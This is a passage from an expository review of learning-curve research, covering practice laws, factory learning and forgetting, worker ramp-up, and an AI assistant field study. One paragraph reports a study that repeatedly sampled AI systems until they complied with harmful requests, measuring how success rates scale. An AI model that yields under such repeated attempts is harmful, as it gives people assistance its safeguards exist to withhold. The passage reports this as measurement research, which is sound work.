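When *τ* is zero, the curve is the ordinary exponential. With *r* = 0.2 and *τ* = 10, a learner still has 63% of the removable time left after ten trials, compared with 14% without the delay. The learner then improves quickly, with 17% left after twenty trials and 3% after thirty. The share of the remaining removable time that each trial removes starts low and rises towards the ordinary exponential's constant share, whereas the power law predicts that this share falls with practice.

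Evans and colleagues scored each function on how well it should predict observations left out of the fit, so that a function couldn't win just by being flexible. The delayed exponential came first in 11 data sets, the ordinary exponential in 4, and the delayed power function in 2, both on mental arithmetic. The ordinary power function never came first. Three of these wins were too narrow to mean much, including one of the two for the delayed power function. They also tried the version of the power law that allows for practice before the experiment, and it did worse than the delayed power function every time.

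The difference matters most at the ends of the curve. For one participant who practised a complex sequence of key presses, the exponential put the typical time at 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.71 seconds after extensive practice. The power function put it at 15.9 seconds and 0.11 seconds, and the second figure is too short for anyone to press the whole sequence. The zero asymptote that Logan obtained for his hardest equations may well be an underestimate of the same kind.

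For short laboratory tasks, the exponential probably describes individuals better, usually with a slow start. But these tasks take seconds, and the analysis used only the times of correct answers, so the result is weak evidence about a job in which each task takes a day and no two are quite alike.

### Plateaus and jumps

Both functions also assume that improvement is smooth. In a study of people learning telegraphic code published in 1899, Bryan and Harter described a plateau, a stretch without visible improvement before progress resumed. According to the summary in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026), the plateau occurred because learners were moving from letters to words and from words to phrases. Their skill was changing while their measured performance stayed the same.

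Evans and colleagues cite Keller's 1958 paper, *The Phantom Plateau*, for the observation that plateaus tend to disappear when learners can rest and are taught the best strategy at the start. Laboratories usually provide both. A new employee often has to find the best strategy alone, so workplace curves may well be less smooth than laboratory ones.

Averaging can hide sudden improvement completely. Suppose each of a hundred workers takes 60 minutes to do a job until they notice a shortcut, and 20 minutes from then on. On each attempt, a worker who hasn't noticed it has a 10% chance of doing so. The expected average after *n* attempts is 20 + 40 × 0.9^*n* minutes, a smooth exponential that reaches 34 minutes after ten attempts, although no worker takes 34 minutes. If some workers are more likely than others to notice the shortcut, the average bends towards a power function, just as it does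 with gradual learners. Similarly, the average curve for AI agents on the benchmark EdgeBench is smooth, although their curves on single tasks are irregular.

In *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, Delaney, Reder and colleagues (1998) looked for abrupt drops in people's solution times in four mental arithmetic experiments. They fitted power functions to the combined data and then separately for each person and each strategy. In all four, the separate curves matched individuals' times significantly better than a single power function did. A new strategy often replaces several steps of calculation with one act of remembering, so a person's time can drop abruptly at the switch. The power law would then hold more narrowly, for improvement within one method. However, comparing one power function with several doesn't show whether exponentials would have fitted better.

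Rickard's 2004 experiment used difficult alphabet equations, and Evans and colleagues counted sharp transitions in 71% of its practice series. In around half of all the series, people occasionally reverted to the slow method after finding the fast one. The delayed exponential still fit these data better than the ordinary one, but it fit the series with reversions badly because a few very slow answers late in practice pulled the whole curve upwards.

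Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, treat irregularities in an individual's learning curve as clues to when the person may be inventing a new method. Someone who abandons a familiar method may get slower before the new one makes them faster, which would appear as a dip followed by a leap. Gray and Lindstedt reanalysed two classic studies of individuals and found plateaus and dips that led to such leaps. For a third study they used changepoint analysis, a statistical method for locating abrupt changes in a series. A dip can also come from fatigue, so the researcher still has to find out what the person was doing differently.

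### How often each situation comes up

Novikov, a control theorist, explains learning curves largely by factors outside the learner. In his model, the learner meets a series of situations. Experience is the set of situations the learner already knows how to handle, and the level of learning is the probability that the next situation is in that set.

In the simplest version, the learner masters a situation on first meeting it and never forgets. If situation *i* comes up with probability *pᵢ* each time, the chance that it has not come up in *t* encounters is (1 − *pᵢ*)^*t*. The level of learning is therefore

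*L*(*t*) = 1 − Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^*t*

where the sum is the probability that the next situation is new. If there are *K* equally common situations, that probability is (1 − 1/*K*)^*t*, or roughly e^(−*t*/*K*), which is an exponential.

Now suppose the situations have a heavy tail, with a few common and a great many rare, so that the probability of the *i*-th most common is proportional to *i*^(−(1+*α*)). After *t* encounters, the learner has probably met the situations whose probability is above about 1/*t*, of which there are roughly *t*^(1/(1+*α*)). The total probability of the rest falls as that number to the power −*α*, so the chance of meeting something new falls as *t*^(−*α*/(1+*α*)), which is a power law. Its exponent is always below 1, like most of the exponents Newell and Rosenbloom collected.

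The table applies this to a support engineer at two hypothetical firms who learns to handle each kind of request after seeing it once. At one firm, 100 kinds of request are equally common. At the other, the frequency of each kind is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, so *α* = 1.

| Requests handled | Chance that the next kind is new, equal frequencies | Chance that the next kind is new, heavy tail |
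|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 21% |
| 100 | 37% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 2% |

Both columns describe the same engineer. At the first firm she looks like a slow starter who eventually masters everything, and at the second like a quick starter who then improves slowly. The arithmetic is the same as for the clerks, since each kind of request has its own exponential and the curve is their sum.

The model also suggests why learning curves might differ between laboratories and jobs. Experimenters often present every item the same number of times, which favours an exponential curve. In real work, an employee probably sees a few problems frequently and many others only once a year.

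Another version of the model adds forgetting. If each encounter with an unmastered situation leads to mastery with probability *w*, and each encounter with a mastered one leads to forgetting with probability *u*, the level of learning approaches *w*/(*w* + *u*). With *w* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.1, it levels off at 90%. Better notes could raise this asymptote, even though it looks like the limit of a person's ability.

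Novikov states the main limits of his model. It treats each situation as either mastered or not, so it cannot represent transfer between situations, interference between them, or generalisation to new ones. These omissions are serious for skilled work. For example, people who had learned one text editor had an advantage with the next, but under this model they would have had to start again. The model also describes the probability that a person knows what to do, whereas the experiments mostly measured time.

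Novikov also claims that the shape of a curve mainly reflects the environment, but his own equations limit how much anyone can infer about the environment from that shape. If all situations are equally common but the learner's chance of mastering a new one falls as the level of learning rises, the curve is also a power law. Someone who sees only the curve can't tell whether it comes from a heavy-tailed environment or this kind of learner. Novikov accepts that different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, and concludes that the curve does not reveal the learner's internal structure.

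### The same shapes without learning

A language model can produce both shapes without learning anything. Researchers sometimes give a model the same problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Each attempt starts from scratch, independent of the others, so the hundredth is no more likely to succeed than the first. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls exponentially with *n*.

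If one problem has a success rate of 0.5 per attempt and another has 0.05, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after ten attempts is 0.1% for the first and 60% for the second. The average of 30% hides this difference, as the average of the two clerks did.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in two sets of results. In one, Pythia language models attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, researchers tried repeatedly to get systems such as Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini to comply with 159 harmful requests. They measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate once failures are rare. For each problem or request, it fell exponentially as attempts increased, but the negative logarithm of the average success rate usually fell as a power law.

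The power law comes from the hardest problems. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if and only if the density of single-attempt success rates *p* behaves like *p*^(*b*−1) near zero. Enough problems must be nearly hopeless that some remain unsolved at every stage. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, had no such tail of hard problems, because every harmful request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, and its average fell faster than any power law.

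They also found that estimating the spread of success rates forecast the exponent better than fitting a line to the average curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, its relative error was about ten times smaller.

The number of problems an agent has solved at least once cannot fall with more attempts, so a rise in that number is not evidence of learning. A higher success rate on later attempts at the same problem would be. Shuffling the order of the attempts is a simple check, because it removes any trend caused by learning but leaves the expected curve unchanged if the attempts are independent.

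### What a fitted curve can support

An average curve is still right for some purposes. A manager who employs both clerks needs their total time, and after 20 reports each, the average of 27 minutes correctly gives about 55 minutes for the pair. A manager hiring only one of them will get someone who takes either 20 minutes or 35, and the average describes neither. For that decision, the spread between people matters at least as much as the mean. The same is true for a user who wants to know how an agent will do on one particular task rather than across a benchmark.

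A fitted curve is riskier to use for forecasting than for summarising. Two formulas can pass close to the same points in the middle of a record and then give very different predictions for the next thousand trials, as they did for the participant with the key presses. A person's earlier times may also give no sign that they are about to find a better method, so a fitted asymptote is best read as the limit for their current method and mix of tasks.

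To find out why a learner improved, a researcher has to change something and see what happens to the curve. Testing the learner on new problems of the same kind can show whether the improvement came from remembered answers or better methods. Equalising how often the problems occur can show how much of the curve's tail came from rare cases. With an agent, the researcher can also erase the stored notes and repeat the same tasks, which is impossible with a person. If the curve comes out the same, the notes didn't cause the improvement.

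## Factory records: learning held by organisations, and its loss

A factory can replace its workers and keep its drawings, machines and written procedures. Factory records, unlike one person's practice curve, can therefore show whether an improvement outlasts the people who made it.

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published the first factory learning curve in 1936. He found that the labour, materials and overheads that went into each aircraft fell as the total number built rose. Economists now call this relationship Wright's law:

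*c*(*n*) = *c*(1) × *n*^(−*b*)

*c*(*n*) is the money or hours of labour needed to make the *n*th unit, and *b* is the rate of learning. The formula is the power law of practice with no asymptote and no earlier practice. But *n* counts everything the factory has made, so the thousandth aircraft may be the first that a new riveter has worked on.

Every doubling of the number of units multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). This factor is the progress ratio, and a higher ratio means slower learning. For a ratio of 80%, *b* = −log 0.8 / log 2, or about 0.32. Engineers often call this a "20 percent learning curve", a rule that Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), traces to Wright's estimates.

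| Unit | Cost at a 70% ratio (*b* = 0.51) | Cost at an 80% ratio (*b* = 0.32) | Cost at a 90% ratio (*b* = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| 4 | 49 | 64 | 81 |
| 8 | 34.3 | 51.2 | 72.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 35.0 |

Even with a constant ratio, costs fall more slowly over time if the production rate is steady, because each doubling of total output takes longer. A plant that builds 20 aircraft a year takes one year to go from a total of 20 to 40, two more to reach 80 and another four to reach 160. Some firms apply the ratio to the average cost of all units so far, rather than to the cost of the latest unit. If the first unit cost 100, an 80% ratio then means that the first two average 80, so the second must have cost 60.

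Ratios vary a good deal. In 1984, John Dutton and Annie Thomas collected 108 of them from field studies in many industries. The most common values were just above 80%, but the full range was about 55% to 108%, and a ratio above 100% means costs rose with output. Even within one industry, Armen Alchian found different rates for different types of military aircraft from the Second World War. Jovanovic (1995) describes gains from a few percentage points in some individual activities to tenfold in group activities such as assembling airframes. A tenfold gain takes about 1,300 units at an 80% ratio and about 90 at a 70% ratio, so a forecaster who assumes the usual 80% for a new product could be badly wrong.

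### How much of the fall is learning

Costs can fall as output grows even if nobody learns from the work. Cheaper products sell better, so a cost reduction from any source tends to raise cumulative output. Tools and materials also improve over time, regardless of how much a factory produces. Jovanovic adds that much apparent learning by doing results from costly investment at the start of production, when firms train workers, assign extra engineers and get new equipment running. The benefits last, but they do not come from repetition alone.

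The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. American yards built about 2,700 of them during the Second World War. The government needed the ships for the war whether or not they became cheaper, so falling costs are unlikely to have driven the rise in output. Labour productivity rose rapidly while the design changed little, and economists came to treat the yards as a textbook example of learning by doing.

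Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records in the National Archives to gather new data on investment in the yards and the quality of the ships. His estimates of the rate of learning were sensitive to whether he included the investment. For example, suppose a yard's hours per ship fall from 100 to 41 between the first ship and the sixteenth, which is a ratio of 80% over four doublings of output. If new cranes and welding equipment would have cut the hours by a quarter on their own, experience accounts only for a fall from 100 to about 55, and the ratio for learning is 86%.

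Thompson also found that the yards had achieved part of the measured gain by lowering quality. Some Liberty ships developed cracks in their welded hulls, and a few broke in two. Later repairs offset some of the hours saved in building a ship, so any learning curve that records only speed can overstate the gain.

Investment and learning are hard to separate completely, because managers may learn which crane to buy only after building twenty ships. Either way, someone who joins the yard after the cranes arrive will probably work faster on their first day than an equally skilled person who joined a year earlier did on theirs.

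### Where the knowledge sits

Hours per unit can't show whether the workers improved or the factory around them did. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) investigated this using detailed records from a major car maker's assembly plant. Its main measure, defects per car, fell steeply in the first weeks of production.

The plant started with one shift and added a second some weeks later. The second shift began with a defect level close to what the first shift had reached by then, so the new workers skipped most of the learning curve. If the knowledge had been held mainly by the first workers themselves, the second shift should have started with roughly as many defects as the first had at launch, and then improved along the same curve.

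Levitt and colleagues also found that worker absences had little effect on defects, so the plant did not depend much on having a particular person at a particular station. The effect could have been large. For example, if each station's regular worker caused one defect in every hundred cars and an unpractised substitute caused five, putting substitutes at a tenth of these stations would raise their total defects by 40%.

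Levitt and colleagues concluded that the plant's workers were an important channel for the knowledge, but that most of it did not stay with them. The plant had systems for measuring and improving productivity, which could have turned one person's observation into a change for everyone. For example, if a worker reports that a door seal keeps slipping, an engineer can change the clip or the station's instructions so that the next person to work there doesn't have the problem.

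Neither test shows that the plant could have replaced all its workers at once. Only a few people are absent at a time, and a substitute can ask the person at the next station. Workers on the second shift can also learn by watching or talking to those on the first, in which case some of the knowledge passed from person to person without becoming part of a procedure. Car assembly is also unusually easy for substitutes, because each station repeats a short job on car after car.

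Benkard notes that aircraft makers learn mainly because their workers become more efficient through repetition, and that workers may spend as long as four weeks on a single assembly. In capital-intensive industries such as chemicals and semiconductors, by contrast, most of the learning comes from engineers making small adjustments to the process. A firm whose knowledge is mainly in its workers can lose more of it when they leave.

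### Forgetting and turnover

Wright's law has no place for such losses, because cumulative output never falls. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, therefore replaced it with a stock of experience that fades. In the version that Benkard used,

*E*(*t*) = *δE*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t* − 1)

where *E*(*t*) is the firm's experience in month *t*, *q*(*t* − 1) is the previous month's output, and *δ* is the share of experience that survives each month. If *δ* is 1, nothing fades and the formula gives ordinary cumulative output. If *δ* is below 1, a factory with steady output *q* approaches a ceiling of *q*/(1 − *δ*), at which each month's production only makes up for what the factory loses. Forgetting thus gives Wright's law an asymptote.

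Argote and colleagues applied their model to the Liberty shipyards and estimated that a yard retained about 75% of its experience from one month to the next (*δ* ≈ 0.75). At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have only 3% of its experience left after a year.

Benkard had records well suited to detecting forgetting. They gave the direct labour that Lockheed spent on nearly all of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. Output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year with the airline market. By the 112th aircraft, in the fifth year, the labour required had fallen to 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first one took, but it then rose again. Wright's law fits the first 112 aircraft well, with a progress ratio of 70%, but it can't describe the whole record.

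Allowing experience to fade cut the squared error of Benkard's model by about three-quarters. His preferred estimate of *δ* was 0.96, meaning that 61% of the experience at the start of a year survived to its end. Several other explanations for the rise in hours fail. Lockheed's machinists went on strike at the end of 1977, but hours peaked again in March 1980, long after the strike. Keeping idle workers on the payroll would have made hours per aircraft highest when output was lowest, but they peaked when output did.

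Lockheed could have lost learning without any worker forgetting anything. It laid people off in slack periods and often couldn't get the same people back. Its union contract magnified the disruption, because the company had to fill vacancies from within wherever possible, even if that meant retraining. Each promotion left another vacancy, so a single opening could move as many as ten people into new positions. A worker with twenty years at Lockheed could therefore be a beginner at the job. Benkard's data can't separate these losses from forgetting by individuals. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, suggests that such forgetting may be considerable for procedures but negligible for skills like riding a bicycle.

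The size of the loss is in dispute, especially for the Liberty ships. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used data from original records and controlled for changes in the mix of ships that each yard built. His rates of forgetting were much smaller than earlier estimates and "may well be zero". The mix matters because a more difficult ship takes more hours to build, and an analyst who overlooks a yard's switch to one may mistake the extra hours for forgetting. Benkard saw a mild version of this problem when he ignored the differences between two types of L-1011, which lowered his estimate of yearly retention from 61% to 55%.

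The table shows how a year without production would affect a factory with a progress ratio of 80%. The last column gives the ceiling on experience for a factory that builds two units a month indefinitely.

| Monthly retention (*δ*) | Experience left after the year | Labour per unit after the stop (before = 100) | Ceiling at two units a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships) | 3% | 304 | 8 units |
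| 0.96 (Benkard, L-1011) | 61% | 117 | 50 units |
| 1.00 (no forgetting, which Thompson considers possible) | 100% | 100 | None |

The factory would have to start almost from the beginning under the first estimate, but would have a moderate setback under the second. The L-1011 evidence seems stronger to the extent that it rests on a visible rise in hours at a company that made few technological changes after production began. But it concerns one aircraft and one unusual labour contract. Forgetting is very hard to detect when production is steady. Benkard points out that a smooth record could fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting.

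If experience fades, the pace of work matters as well as the amount. Under Wright's law, the average labour per aircraft depends on how many aircraft the factory builds, not how quickly. In Benkard's simulation of a steady programme with a single type of L-1011, raising output from about 20 to 40 aircraft a year cut the average labour per aircraft by 13%, because less experience faded between one aircraft and the next.

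### What a newcomer inherits

Like the car plant's second shift, shipyards that began production later may have had a head start. Argote and colleagues found some evidence that they were more productive than yards that began early. Once a yard was running, however, it did not appear to benefit from what other yards were learning. One possible reason is that a new yard can copy a layout or a sequence of work before it has formed habits, while an established yard would have to interrupt production to change. Aircraft executives told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could set productivity back by upsetting workers' routines.

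An inherited improvement also loses value when the work changes. In 1978 Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. The same plants built it alongside the older types, yet only about 70% of the experience carried over. Benkard estimated that the first one took roughly 25% more labour than another aircraft of the original type would have. He also estimated that building the two types in equal numbers would keep the labour for each about 11% higher than if Lockheed had built only one type.

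Newcomers can therefore start well down a learning curve if procedures and equipment already include earlier workers' improvements. But those improvements lose value when the product changes, and knowledge that only workers hold can be lost when they leave. An agent's saved notes can give a new session a similar head start if the agent can find and apply them. Staff turnover and forgetting don't erase the notes, but a note about last month's code can be as out of date as an assembly instruction for the old fuselage.

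## Personnel records: how output rises with time in the job

Factory records combine everyone's work, so to see how a single new employee improves, economists use personnel records that show each worker's output and tenure (time in the job). Much of the earlier research had only wage data and treated a rise in pay as a sign of a rise in output. *Tenure and output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2008) used data on both pay and output for the staff of a company that fits car windscreens. Most of them worked alone, so it was clear how much each person produced. Output rose by 53% in the first eight months in the job.

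De Grip, Sauermann and Sieben (2016), in *The Role of Peers in Estimating Tenure-Performance Profiles*, followed 284 new workers week by week at a telephone company's call centre in the Netherlands. Everyone took the same kinds of calls, regardless of tenure. The study measured performance as 100 divided by the average number of seconds a worker spent on a call, including time spent logging it. Performance was 48% higher after six months than in the first month, and 64% higher after a year. A call that took ten minutes in the first month would therefore take about 6 minutes 45 seconds after six months and 6 minutes 6 seconds after a year.

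The gain was much smaller for New York taxi drivers. *Learning by Driving* (Haggag, McManus and Paci, 2017) used records of all 171 million yellow-taxi rides in the city in 2009 to compare 1,771 drivers who seemed to have started that year with 4,522 experienced ones. Its main measure was a driver's fares in the hour after the third drop-off of a shift. All drivers charge the same prices and use similar cars, so differences in earnings depend mostly on how well they find passengers. The average new driver earned 7% more per hour on the hundredth shift than on the first.

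| Study | Workers | Measure of output | Gain | When improvement slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Lazear | Windscreen installers | Individual output | 53% | After about eight months |
| De Grip and colleagues | 284 new call-centre workers | Speed of handling calls | 48% in six months, 64% in a year | Sharply after a few weeks, with small gains all year |
| Haggag and colleagues | 1,771 new taxi drivers | Fares in one hour of a shift | 7% over 100 shifts | After about 40 shifts, or two months |

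Some of these figures are less precise than they look. De Grip and colleagues cite the windscreen study for an 82% gain after a year, and they say in one passage that the 53% gain took eight months and in another that it took six.

The size of the gain also depends on where people start. De Grip and colleagues mention a study of Navy recruiters whose performance rose by about 350% in the first year, largely because they achieved so little in the first month. The call-centre workers had about three weeks of training before their first measured week. New taxi drivers had to take a course of 24 or 80 hours and pass a test on the city's geography, and 44% of licence applicants in 1991 had previously driven for a living.

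Even within one job, the newcomer's disadvantage depends on the task. Haggag and colleagues ranked combinations of neighbourhood and hour by how much experienced drivers earned after a drop-off there. In the hardest quarter of these combinations, drivers on their first shift earned 14% less than experienced drivers and needed about 67 shifts to catch up. In the easiest quarter, the gap was only 2%. A benchmark of easy tasks could therefore show almost no difference between a newcomer and an experienced worker.

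For the call centre, a simple formula described the first year well:

*y*(*d*) = *α* + *β* log *d*

Here *y* is performance, *d* is weeks of tenure, *α* is the starting level and *β* is the rate of learning. Every doubling of tenure adds the same amount, so performance improves as much from week 4 to week 8 as from week 26 to week 52. With *β* at 0.04, near the middle of the estimates, each doubling adds about 0.028, or 9% of the new workers' average performance of 0.30. The formula has no asymptote, so it can summarise a first year but not a whole career.

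All three jobs consist of short tasks that people repeat many times a day, with quick results. Ramp-up probably takes longer in jobs where a single task lasts a week.

### Who leaves, and who gets the good shifts

Comparing long-serving staff with new staff on the same day can overstate ramp-up, because weak performers may be more likely to quit or lose their jobs. The long-serving group can then look better even if nobody has learned anything. The table shows how many tickets each of four invented support workers closes in a week.

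| Worker | First month | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 12 |
| Ben | 10 | 12 |
| Carl | 6 | Left |
| Dina | 6 | Left |
| Average of those present | 8 | 12 |

The average rose by 50%, but Ana and Ben each improved by only 20%. Half of the apparent gain, two tickets a week, came from Carl and Dina leaving.

Economists correct for this by giving each worker a separate baseline in the statistical model, called a fixed effect:

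*y*(*i*, *t*) = *δ*(*i*) + *θ* log *e*(*i*, *t*)

*y*(*i*, *t*) is the output of worker *i* at time *t*, *e* is that worker's experience so far, *δ*(*i*) is the worker's own baseline and *θ* is the rate of learning. The model in effect compares each worker's output with their own average. Ana's average is 11, so her output counts as a rise from 1 below that average to 1 above it. Carl and Dina have only one observation each, so they don't affect the estimate of *θ*.

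Even after this correction, the two-ticket gain overstates what the next four recruits will achieve on average if Carl and Dina left because they were making no progress. The records don't show how much someone who left would have learned had they stayed. The bias can also run in the opposite direction, for example if the best workers are promoted out of the job first.

In the taxi records, schedules distorted the estimated gain from experience more than differences between drivers did. In a simple comparison, new drivers' earnings rose 23% between the first shift and the hundredth. But fleets tend to assign shifts by seniority, and some shifts pay much better than others. Experienced drivers averaged $30.80 an hour at the times of the week when new drivers were scarcest, and $21.37 when new drivers were most common. When Haggag and colleagues compared drivers who were working in the same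 hour and had just dropped someone off in the same neighbourhood, the gain shrank to about 10%. Adding a fixed effect for each driver reduced it to 7%.

Departures could have biased the call centre results far more, because about two-thirds of the new workers left the department within a year. Yet De Grip and colleagues found that those who left and those who stayed had similar learning curves. People who left in the first three months improved more slowly than the others, but later leavers did not differ significantly from stayers.

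Adding fixed effects raised the estimated rate of learning in the call-centre data. This is probably because many workers left during the early weeks, when output rises steeply, so the flatter part of the curve comes only from those who stayed. When De Grip and colleagues used only the first three or six months of data, fixed effects lowered the estimate, as they usually do.

As with the Liberty ships, some of the gain in speed could have come from lower-quality work. At the call centre, the share of customers who called again within seven days seems to have risen a little during a worker's first three months. Performance measured with a penalty for repeat calls still rose strongly with tenure, and customers' ratings hardly changed. So most of the gain in speed was real, although new workers may have gained some of it by ending calls too soon.

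### Time lost during ramp-up, and help from colleagues

De Grip and colleagues estimated how much working time an employer loses while a newcomer ramps up. For each week, they multiplied the extra time the newcomer needed per call by the number of calls an experienced worker handles, then added up the weeks.

Over the first year, the total came to 127 hours per new worker. That is about 12% of the 1,090 hours the average worker put in, and almost the same as the 124 hours of formal training the company paid for. An employer who counts only the training therefore misses about half the cost.

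The time lost to ramp-up seemed to depend on a newcomer's teammates. It was 102 hours in teams with more experienced members, compared with 160 hours in less experienced teams. Up to eight members of a team sat together without dividing walls, so a newcomer could listen to colleagues or ask them a question during a call. General management assigned new workers to whichever teams had vacancies, which makes it less likely that the best newcomers went to the most experienced teams.

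This result is weaker than the 58-hour difference suggests. In the simplest test, the average tenure of a newcomer's teammates had no statistically significant effect on performance. The learning curves in more and less experienced teams differed significantly only in the first three months. When De Grip and colleagues randomly assigned workers imaginary teammates 1,000 times, 5.7% of the trials produced a larger estimated effect than the real teams did. Newcomers plausibly learned from experienced teammates, but the data don't firmly establish it.

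### General skill and knowledge of one place

A rise in output with tenure still mixes practice with context. To separate them, researchers look for people who carry their skill between places.

In a 2006 study, Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano examined heart surgeons who operated at several hospitals during the same period. A surgeon's results at one hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon had recently performed there, but operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. This suggests that even a highly skilled person can lack something that only experience at a particular hospital provides, such as familiarity with its staff and equipment. General skill may still be important in surgery, because these surgeons had trained for years and a few more operations elsewhere probably added little to it.

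Teachers who change grade offer a similar comparison, because they still know how to run a classroom but have to learn a new curriculum. In a 2014 study, Ben Ost found that general teaching experience and experience with a particular grade both helped teachers improve.

The taxi data allow a finer test. Passengers choose where rides end, so a driver who drops someone off in an unfamiliar neighbourhood has usually not chosen to go there. Haggag and colleagues also found that new and experienced drivers working in the same hour ended up in equally lucrative places. They could therefore count each new driver's earlier drop-offs in the same neighbourhood and elsewhere, and see which count predicted how soon the driver found another passenger.

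A driver who had already made 100 drop-offs in a neighbourhood spent an estimated 7% less time looking for the next passenger there than a driver who had made none. Drop-offs elsewhere in the city, even in the same larger district, had no detectable effect on that search time.

Experience elsewhere did raise a driver's earnings over the full hour. This could be general skill, but the hour usually includes two or three rides, which may end in other neighbourhoods the driver already knew. Local knowledge can therefore look like general skill in a broad measure of output.

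Drivers with more experience in a neighbourhood were also more likely to look for their next passenger there, while those with more experience elsewhere were more willing to leave. Local knowledge thus seems to affect what people choose to do next as well as how well they do it.

### An assistant that passes on experienced workers' methods

Some of what people learn during ramp-up may be facts and good answers that an employer could write down and give to newcomers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that this can work. It studies 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by text chat for a large company that sells business software.

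The company introduced an AI assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that the system learned the most skilled workers' behaviour from successful conversations and suggested it to novices.

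Workers received the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Suppose people who get the assistant in March go from 2.0 resolved problems an hour to 2.5, while those still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.2. The waiting group's gain of 0.2 must come from something else, such as ordinary experience or easier questions. The estimated effect of the assistant is the remaining 0.3. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant.

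On average, the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gain to shorter chats, workers handling more chats at once, and a small rise in the share of problems resolved. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30% more problems per hour. The most skilled and experienced workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. In the 2023 draft, the gains were 14% on average and 34% for novices.

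Workers who had the assistant and two months of tenure performed as well as workers without it who had more than six months. The assistant probably helped people reach roughly the same level sooner, rather than tripling the value of every month of experience. If the call-centre formula above applied here, tripling *d* would raise performance by *β* log 3 for everyone, including veterans, but veterans gained very little.

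The gains were largest for moderately rare problems. Workers already knew how to handle the common ones, and the system had too little training data to help with the rarest. This fits Novikov's model, in which the long tail of a learning curve comes from situations that each person rarely sees. A worker might see a particular fault once a year, while the company's records contain hundreds of examples.

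However, the assistant also made workers' English more fluent, particularly outside the United States, so some of the improvement was in a general skill rather than workplace knowledge. There was suggestive evidence that less skilled workers began to write more like their skilled colleagues, but this could come from better explanations of the software, a better tone or both.

The assistant also made newer workers less likely to quit. That would complicate a simple comparison of workers by tenure, because the longer-serving group would now include people who would otherwise have left early.

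### What happened when the assistant went down

Workers who copy an assistant's good suggestions may produce more without getting better at the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this using outages, when technical faults occasionally made the assistant unavailable. During outages, workers who had used the assistant were still more productive than before they first received it.

The gain during outages was largest for workers who had used the assistant longer and followed its suggestions more closely. Ordinary experience would also have made people faster over those months, but it doesn't explain why the gain depended on how closely they followed the suggestions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the most diligent workers might both follow advice more closely and learn more from everything else. Still, it is much stronger than a measurement taken only with the assistant running.

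*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which examines performance in settings that prohibit AI, treats the outage result as an exception, since most studies measure people's output while they have the tool. One company's result doesn't show that every AI assistant leaves its users more skilled.

Field studies from 2025 and 2026 support parts of the original result and limit others. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a customer service experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An AI tool improved interactions with customers but not the rate at which their problems were resolved, and it disrupted the work of the best performers. These results may differ from the original partly because the work was different. The software company's chats were relatively long and complex, which probably gave an assistant more useful knowledge to pass on.

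Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a financial services company that used AI to give call-centre workers feedback and guide their training. The system, which the company introduced in stages, cut the time spent on calls by 10%. The effect was larger for workers with short tenure, because they kept clients on hold for less time. Workers may put clients on hold to look something up or ask a colleague, so hold time would fall if the training had supplied some of the knowledge they lacked. The AI guided people's training rather than suggesting what to say, so the study does not replicate the software company's experiment.

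Together, these results suggest that an employer can write down some of the knowledge people gain during ramp-up and pass it on, but they don't show that all of it can be passed on. Even with the assistant's suggestions, newcomers at the software company took about two months to match colleagues with more than six months of experience. The assistant also depended on chat records, and many jobs leave much poorer records.

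The results also don't show an AI agent learning from experience. The learning curves that Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare plot the number of problems workers resolved against the workers' tenure. The assistant's advice came from training on other people's conversations, and every result in the study could have occurred even if the quality of that advice never changed. To measure the assistant's learning, researchers would have to plot the quality of its suggestions against the number of chats it had handled.

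This kind of assistant also depends on people continuing to find good answers. The best workers in the study increasingly followed its suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if these workers contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the assistant may be worse at handling new problems.

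## Studies of developers joining a software project

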